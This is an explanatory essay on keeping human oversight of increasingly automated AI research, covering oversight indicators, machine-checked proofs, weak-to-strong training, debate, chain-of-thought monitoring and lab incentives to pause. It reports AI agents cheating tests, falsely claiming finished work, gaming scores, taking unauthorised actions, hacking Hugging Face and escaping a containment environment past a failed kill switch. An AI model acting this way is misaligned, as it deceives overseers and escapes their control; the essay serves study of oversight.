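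Piper writes that this is the plan for the following spring. OpenAI's own post gives a later target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI says it had already reached its September 2026 goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had answered this kind of criticism two days earlier, saying that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The automated researcher it wants to build would work under human supervision. Pachocki, quoted by Kahn, says the core challenge is to automate research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

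OpenAI's reply describes who makes the decisions now, and Piper describes where the work is going, so both could be right. People could keep every decision that OpenAI lists and still lose track of the research between those decisions. An executive who relied on tests that AI systems had designed, run and summarised could still refuse to scale up a model, but would have little independent basis for doing so.

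Anthropic's account of the future is close to Piper's. The company says the human role is narrowing at each step of AI development. If AI systems become able to build their successors, it expects people to shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI.

That might mean more hours of human oversight than today. Suppose 1,000 employees go from spending 10% of their time on oversight to 80%, while the amount of AI work grows 100-fold. Oversight hours rise eightfold, but each piece of work gets less than a tenth of the attention it got before. Piper's claim that oversight will shrink is right about attention per piece of work, which matters more than total hours if a single bad change can do serious damage. How much this drop in attention matters also depends on whether AI tools let people check more in each hour.

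### Indicators of lost oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to review, making each decision more consequential and leaving fewer researchers who know the systems well. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed records and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept. If agents do the routine work, researchers also have more time for oversight, although a company might use that time to advance capabilities instead.

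In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 indicators that companies and outsiders could track:

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | How well AI does research tasks, such as replicating papers and choosing ideas |
| Comparison trials | How AI systems, people and mixed teams perform on the same research tasks |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often oversight systems catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research |
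| Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies towards sabotage, deception or cheating in tests |
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given level of performance takes each year |
| Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in setting priorities, approving training runs and deploying models |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend on each activity, including oversight |
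| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of oversight |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research or hide misbehaviour |
| Researcher headcount | The number, seniority and performance of human researchers |
| Compute distribution | How a company divides its compute among research activities |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all AI research spending |
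| Permission lists | What AI systems may do with each level of human approval, including none |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together because each can be misleading on its own. A company might cut its research staff because AI had replaced them or because the company was short of money. A much clearer warning would be AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also became more common.

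Anthropic's September measurements cover the share of research that AI leads, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Oversight retrospectives would test Piper's worry most directly. Suppose a company finds defects in 2% of the AI-generated changes that people reviewed closely and in 10% of those they barely looked at. If the two groups were otherwise similar, close review would be preventing four-fifths of the defects, and any cut to it would measurably increase them. If both rates were 2%, the company could review less without adding many defects, at least of the kinds it knows how to find.

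The groups would rarely be similar, because people look hardest at the changes they think are risky. To make them similar, the company would have to choose some changes at random for close review, including ones that looked safe. Chan and colleagues consider these retrospectives the most laborious way for a company to track oversight. They suggest starting with easier methods, such as recording how researchers spend their time and listing what agents may do without approval.

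## Can people oversee systems more capable than themselves?

Oversight retrospectives work only if people reviewing closely can recognise defects. That gets harder as AI systems become better at research than the reviewers. Oversight can continue past human-level AI only if people can judge work they could not have done themselves.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

People often judge work that would be much harder for them to produce. Building a timetable for a school of 1,000 pupils can take weeks, but anyone can check the finished timetable for clashes in an afternoon. Many problems are like this because finding a solution means searching a vast number of possibilities, while checking a solution means examining only that one.

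Checking work may be no easier than producing it when the reviewer has to confirm that something is absent. A reviewer can easily confirm that a program has a bug once someone supplies the input that triggers it. To confirm that the program has no hidden harmful function, the reviewer has to rule out harmful behavior on every input, which may take longer than writing the program did. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it is impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer.

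A reviewer also needs a standard to check against. Everyone agrees on what a timetable clash is, but teachers may disagree about whether the timetable is good for the pupils.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is the most favourable case because it has an exact standard that a machine can apply. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive they are. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), a presentation by the language's chief architect, people can also export a proof and check it independently.

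De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a compression library, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, which ordinary testing could not have shown. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to put the argument into Lean and verify it. Anyone could then check the mathematics without taking OpenAI's word for it. Such checks are valuable because AI systems make mathematical mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the preprints in October because of errors.

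The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. If someone asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The person also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead. For Navier–Stokes, people could compare OpenAI's theorem with the official wording of the problem, but a new question has no such wording. A reader's comment under the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that the laborious work left for humans is closing this gap between the formal statement and what people meant. The commenter adds that the gap narrows as proofs become easier to produce, because people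 can try out a statement, see what follows from it and correct it.

People also have to check what the proof assumes. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bogus proof of the theorem that exploited a flaw in Lean's software. Volunteers and developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours after it was reported and the rest within five days. The bogus proof used an option that makes Lean trust its compiler as well as its kernel. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included that option, so someone who read the list would have had a reason to be suspicious.

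If a computer checks a proof thousands of pages long, a person might have to read only a page of definitions and assumptions to trust it. A developer could use such proofs to show that the software confining an AI system has certain properties. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem about the model's billions of adjustable numbers.

### Research without an answer key

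Much of what a developer needs to know about a new model has no equivalent of the kernel. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call tasks with clear success criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't specify how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

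Deciding whether a new model is safe is one of these tasks. Because the most dangerous actions are too risky to test directly, researchers have to run honesty tests or study weaker models and judge how much the results reveal about the new model. Capability research usually requires less of this judgement, because researchers can train a model and look at its benchmark score. This is one reason to share Carlsmith's concern that AI could automate capability research before safety research.

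Scientists have often overcome poor judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. But a developer that wrongly judged a superhuman system to be safe might not get a second attempt. Strategic decisions are also hard to learn from. For example, a company that delays a release in the hope that its rivals will do the same never finds out what would have happened if it hadn't delayed.

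Human researchers also make errors that go undetected, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the model taking it. Some current failures are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

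Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. If ten studies of a new model would each miss scheming half the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and makes every study useless, the chance that all ten miss it rises to about 10%. A reviewer could check each study carefully and still underestimate this chance a hundredfold. AI-generated research is especially prone to this problem because many of the agents doing it may be copies of the same model.

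### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Instead of checking every answer, people could train a stronger system on the judgements they are able to make, hoping that it learns what they were trying to teach rather than their mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study this before superhuman systems exist. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, getting some of them wrong. Researchers train a stronger model on those labels and test it against the correct answers. They measure the result as the performance gap recovered:

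performance gap recovered = (strong model's score with weak supervision − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers, the gap is 30 points. If the same model scores 81% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 21 of those points, or 70% of the gap.

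Anthropic's agents worked on this problem for a combined 800 hours in the experiment published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had small models, with about half a billion and four billion adjustable numbers, predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents, each given a different, deliberately vague starting point, then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000 in computing costs.

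The comparison favours the agents somewhat. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also make unlimited submissions to the scoring system, so some of their gains may have come from overfitting to the test.

The agents' best method carried over to new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so a better attempt might succeed, but they noticed that the agents tended to exploit features of the specific models and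 data they worked with.

The agents also gamed the scoring. On math problems, one agent ignored the weak supervisor and picked the most common answer because it was usually right. Others worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team hadn't predicted these tricks, but it detected them and disqualified the results. Anthropic had picked this research problem partly because it had a single objective score.

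Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, which supports the idea that checking can be easier than doing. However, the score depended on correct answers that people already had. If a superhuman system were working on a question nobody could answer, people could still train it on their own judgements, but they couldn't calculate how much of the gap it had recovered.

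In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up on failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. People chose the benchmarks. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

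Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, the weaker model found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released version closed 72%. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one, but it covers only the ten measured problems, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

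### Debate and AI critics

Another approach gives the human judge help from systems as capable as the one under review. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system picks the winner. Each debater is supposed to expose any false claim the other makes.

Debate can sometimes greatly reduce the judge's work. If two systems disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, the judge can ask both for their value halfway through. If they agree there, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times leaves a single step, which the judge can check by hand. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the general question of how little of a debate a judge has to read to reach the right decision. An argument about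 whether a model is safe may not break down so neatly into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these will still require difficult judgement, and that existing methods do not show how to combine the answers when they share assumptions.

Experiments with people have had modest results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on two-choice questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with mistaken beliefs, so debate did correct some mistakes, but the final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When groups of judges decided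 by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the drop could have been due to chance. The accuracy of AI judges matters because a developer that produces thousands of results a day would need them to judge most of those results.

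*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic helps an AI judge when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the paper's version of debate, one system proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem and the critic agrees or disagrees. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, and both conditions held in those three. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A developer could therefore get most of the value from a relatively cheap AI reviewer, at least where answers are clearly right or wrong. The study did not test work that lacks such a clear standard.

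Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers instead tried to settle their differences step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for two stronger ones.

Developers can also use debate in training, so that a system learns to give answers that stand up to criticism. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained this way exploit flaws in their scoring less than models given standard training with an AI judge. They also cite another study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

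### How success changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments involve modest differences in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as overseer and the other tries to defeat it, and gave each model an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_O and its opponent's is E_A:

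chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, while a player rated 400 points below its opponent has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues measured how performance in each game rose with a model's general rating, which came from public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. A model could gain a lot in general ability without gaining much in a particular game.

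They also let overseers work in a chain, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The table gives the estimated chance that every check succeeds when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two AI systems argue | 51.7% |
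| Mafia | Work out with other players who the secret killer is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI system's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate was much higher than the others but barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the capability gap grew.

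These estimates are not forecasts for real laboratories, because the researchers instructed the models to be deceptive, the games were simple, and the models are now old. The results for code are less alarming than they look, because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often but did not hide them better. In debate, more capable judges did better, and the debaters' ability made little difference, which suggests that developers can design oversight that favours the overseer.

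A more capable system can make oversight easier when it assists the overseer. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped precisely when it was better than the judge. The benefit depends on the critic reporting errors honestly, or on two systems having an incentive to expose each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might instead collude to deceive the judge.

Oversight also has to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the chance of still having control after time *t*, if every round of oversight carries the same risk *p* of permanent failure and a new round comes after each interval τ:

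chance of still having control = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If a new round comes every three months and each carries a 10% risk of failure, the chance of having avoided failure falls to half after about 20 months. At a 1% risk, this takes about 17 years. If rounds come faster, these times get shorter unless the risk in each round also falls.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers can do better than a game player if they can see what the other side is thinking. Many current models write out reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, calls the method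 promising but imperfect and warns that it might be fragile.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on this method. Models increasingly mix private reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and that supervision can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. Finally, they can do more without writing anything down.

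Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He hopes that researchers can make written reasoning more informative again, and that monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity can supplement it. OpenAI is working on both. He still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress, but this would happen only if developers waited for that confidence. Anthropic also introduced more thorough monitoring after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

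### What people would still have to verify

All of these methods eventually use AI to oversee AI, which raises the question of who oversees the overseeing AI. When each generation of agents helps to assess the next, as in an iterated handoff, Bowkis and colleagues point out that the assessors have to judge both whether the next generation is safe and whether anyone will be able to check the research it produces about the generation after that. An undetected mistake can therefore pass from one generation to the next even if every agent is trying to help and the developer means to keep people in charge.

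Adding more AI monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two independent monitors each catch 90% of bad actions, together they catch 99%. If both are copies of one model and miss the same actions, together they still catch 90%. People would have to verify how different the monitors are and what they look for. In Anthropic's August study, for example, people chose the benchmarks, and a mistake in that choice would have misled every agent and monitor.

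People would also have to measure how much the monitors miss. In the same study, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read about 1,600 transcripts of research agents at work and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of them, because the agents' misbehaviour still tended to appear in their written reasoning. A person could test this by reading 100 of the remaining 1,560 or so transcripts, chosen at random. If they found no cheating, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the remaining transcripts contained any. But 3% would be about 47 transcripts, so the monitor could still have missed more cases than it caught.

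Reading a larger sample would narrow the range, but only if the reader can recognise cheating. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on problems where someone else knows the answer. Non-experts with AI help could assess work that experts have already judged, or agents could hide errors in a collection of papers for a second team to find. Such tests would show how far AI help extends people's judgement today. They would be less informative about a system better than every available expert, because nobody could supply the answers, and the errors people knew how to plant might be the easiest to find.

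## Why would a developer give up oversight, or keep it?

Oversight takes staff time and computing power that a developer could otherwise use for research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A company with enough chips for 1,200 unmonitored agents could therefore run only about 1,000 monitored ones. OpenAI also tightened its security after its agents hacked into Hugging Face, and says this brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Staff had to decide job by job what could safely resume, and in mid-August many jobs using the Astra models were still waiting.

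A company can budget for costs like these more easily than for time spent waiting for human review, because each week of review holds up more progress as AI speeds up the research. A halt already interrupts more work than it used to. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

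Speed also has direct commercial value. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, transcribed a video that Anthropic made for investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In it, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", the company's term for gains in training efficiency. These gains compound, so two fourfold gains cut the computing needed from 100 units to about six. Brown calls the multipliers a competitive advantage and expects that Claude will eventually discover them "entirely by itself".

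He also says that adapting the company's software to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Claude Mythos did it for AMD chips in three days with basically no human intervention. The video was a sales pitch and may overstate what the model did. Still, a manager who had insisted that engineers follow every step would have lost much of the time saved.

### What a lead can pay for

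A developer that is ahead can delay somewhat without falling behind. Suppose it has a 12-week lead over a rival that works at the same pace and never stops for review. If the developer spends three weeks reviewing each new model before using it to build the next, the rival catches up after four reviews. The table shows how long the lead lasts for different model generations, and how short each review would have to be for the lead to last 60 weeks.

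| Time to build each model | Lead runs out after | Review length that makes the lead last 60 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 60 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 28 weeks | 1 week |
| 1 week | 16 weeks | Less than 2 days |

As AI shortens the time between models, the developer has to use up its lead faster or review each model less. This is also one argument for handing over to AI early, while some of the lead remains.

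Real leads are about this size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If each review took three weeks, a six-month lead would leave time for eight reviews and a 12-month lead for 17.

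The example assumes that the rival never pauses. If both companies stopped for three weeks after each model, the lead would not shrink, so a developer's willingness to wait depends heavily on what it expects its rivals to do. Some developers might race even if they knew everyone else had stopped, and only an outside authority could restrain them. Others race because they expect to be overtaken, and might stop if they had good evidence that their rivals had too.

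The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. This suggests that fear of rivals is a large part of why they develop AI so quickly, although making such a call is easy. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, but that agreement might be hard to reach. The US government was not pressing for a pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

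### Pachocki's argument about pace

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He gives a similar reason for why OpenAI has pursued ever larger computers since about 2017, which is that it thought it needed them to influence the effects of advanced AI. Pachocki believes the company could make its models better at mathematics research, but it currently puts automated AI research and alignment research first because they are more urgent.

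He does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term, but he thinks the current path leads there. He sees two main ways to respond. Developers can steer the process by strengthening alignment and monitoring as AI improves and finding ways to keep people involved, or they can coordinate to slow down until they have more confidence in those measures. He favours doing both.

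Pachocki also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when it needs to.

Someone can consistently think that a race is dangerous and that one company's withdrawal would change little except who wins. But every competitor can reason the same way, and OpenAI's competitors are reacting partly to its effort to stay at the frontier.

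Anthropic has the same difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts safer practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the "top", and that this is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

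In November Pachocki proposed something more definite than "much longer". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit on loss alone while its agents became much better at AI research.

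### Stronger AI as a defence

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks people have only a narrow window to use the best ones to secure critical systems. Later, people will need aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give those protecting computer systems an advantage.

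Every company in a race can make this argument. If company A trains a stronger model to defend against B's next one, B can justify its own next model by pointing to A's. Both may be sincere, but they end up facing more dangerous systems than if neither had gone ahead. Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

The argument supports some steps much better than others. Giving today's best models to defenders lets them find and fix flaws without anyone training a stronger model. Training the next model makes more sense if a hostile group is about to have a similar one. It makes less sense if the developer's model would be the first with a dangerous ability, because someone might steal it or it might break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

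A stronger model also cannot help defenders much if repairs are the slow part. Suppose today's model finds flaws that hospitals and power companies need six months to fix, and attackers will have an equally good model in three months. A better model that only finds more flaws adds to the list of repairs. Defenders need either faster repairs or three more months before attackers catch up. Tighter security around the existing model might delay attackers that long.

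Amodei applies the defence argument to countries. He wants to slow AI development but rejects stopping or pausing it, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. If so, no lead that a US company could realistically build would leave enough time for oversight, and the outcome would depend on agreements between countries.

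### Reasons to keep people involved

The simplest reason to keep people involved is that AI systems still do unreliable work. People had to intervene in over half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful until the agent starts looking for ways around its restrictions, so a company may want to fix the problem for commercial as well as safety reasons.

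In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, argue that developers should build AI to do research with people rather than to improve itself alone. They think this is both safer and more achievable. If they are right that it is more achievable, a company that wanted only results would still keep its researchers closely involved. But it would have less reason to do so once the agents improved so much that people mainly slowed them down, and by then the agents' work might also be much harder to check.

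Security failures can make weak oversight slower than careful oversight. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 and its 11-day pause in September totaled 25 days, longer than one of the three-week reviews in the example above. A company whose model was stolen could lose its whole lead at once.

Companies may also have to pay for the harm they cause. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Amodei thinks AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but says liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

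One reason a developer might give up oversight is that it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If skipping a safety review would earn it $20 billion, the company gains on average by skipping it. Its expected loss is even smaller if the disaster might leave no working court to award damages.

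Customers, investors and recruits can reward caution sooner. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its training delay. One morning's prices are weak evidence of what investors would accept if a delay made the company lose its lead.

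Outsiders can reward a developer only for what they can see. A customer notices when an agent deletes the wrong files, but cannot tell how carefully staff checked the training code for the agent's successor. The company's own researchers can see this, and they can object or resign. Several resigned before Altman raised the idea of a pause in September. But their influence comes partly from being hard to replace, so they will have less of it if AI can do their jobs.

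The people who run these companies may also be afraid of what they are building. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Fear could be the most durable reason for oversight, since it grows stronger as the systems become more capable, but it depends on a few executives being willing to believe bad news about their own work.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

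OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an internal research model that escaped a restricted training environment on September 20. The model had found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and a kill switch failed. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI was willing to stop, but it set the standard for restarting and decided when it had met that standard.

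On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models and onto work such as alignment.

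Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would postpone later developments:

| Measure | Median estimated delay |
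|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

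The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and whatever it discovers in the meantime can go into the January run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next, and does so with every model. All the estimates are very uncertain, and the last two assume much wider or longer use than Anthropic has promised.

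A pause can have benefits beyond delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be far greater than the two or three days of delay suggest. The 14 days also give staff a chance to find problems before a new model starts to influence its successor, although they would have to find them quickly.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a wait of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would use up at most 12 weeks of Anthropic's lead, and probably less, because research with older models would continue. So even a wait he finds far too short could use up much of a company's lead over its closest rival. OpenAI makes a similar point in a proposal for common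 limits, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. A laboratory that holds back by itself can lose ground, whereas under common rules it would know what its rivals also had to do.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to the report. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

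Using a model only internally reduces some dangers, because without access to it, criminals cannot misuse it and rivals cannot train their own models on its answers. But the model can still help build its successor, and outsiders have less chance to discover its faults. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests, before release.

A company might also choose this option for profit. Customers and AI researchers compete for the same chips, and in September OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity. If an hour of a model's time earns $100 from customers but produces research worth $150 to the company, the company does better by using that hour itself. As AI gets better at research, this could be true of more hours. The main reason to keep selling is that sales pay for chips, so a company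 that withheld every new model would need investors willing to wait, or older models that still sold well.

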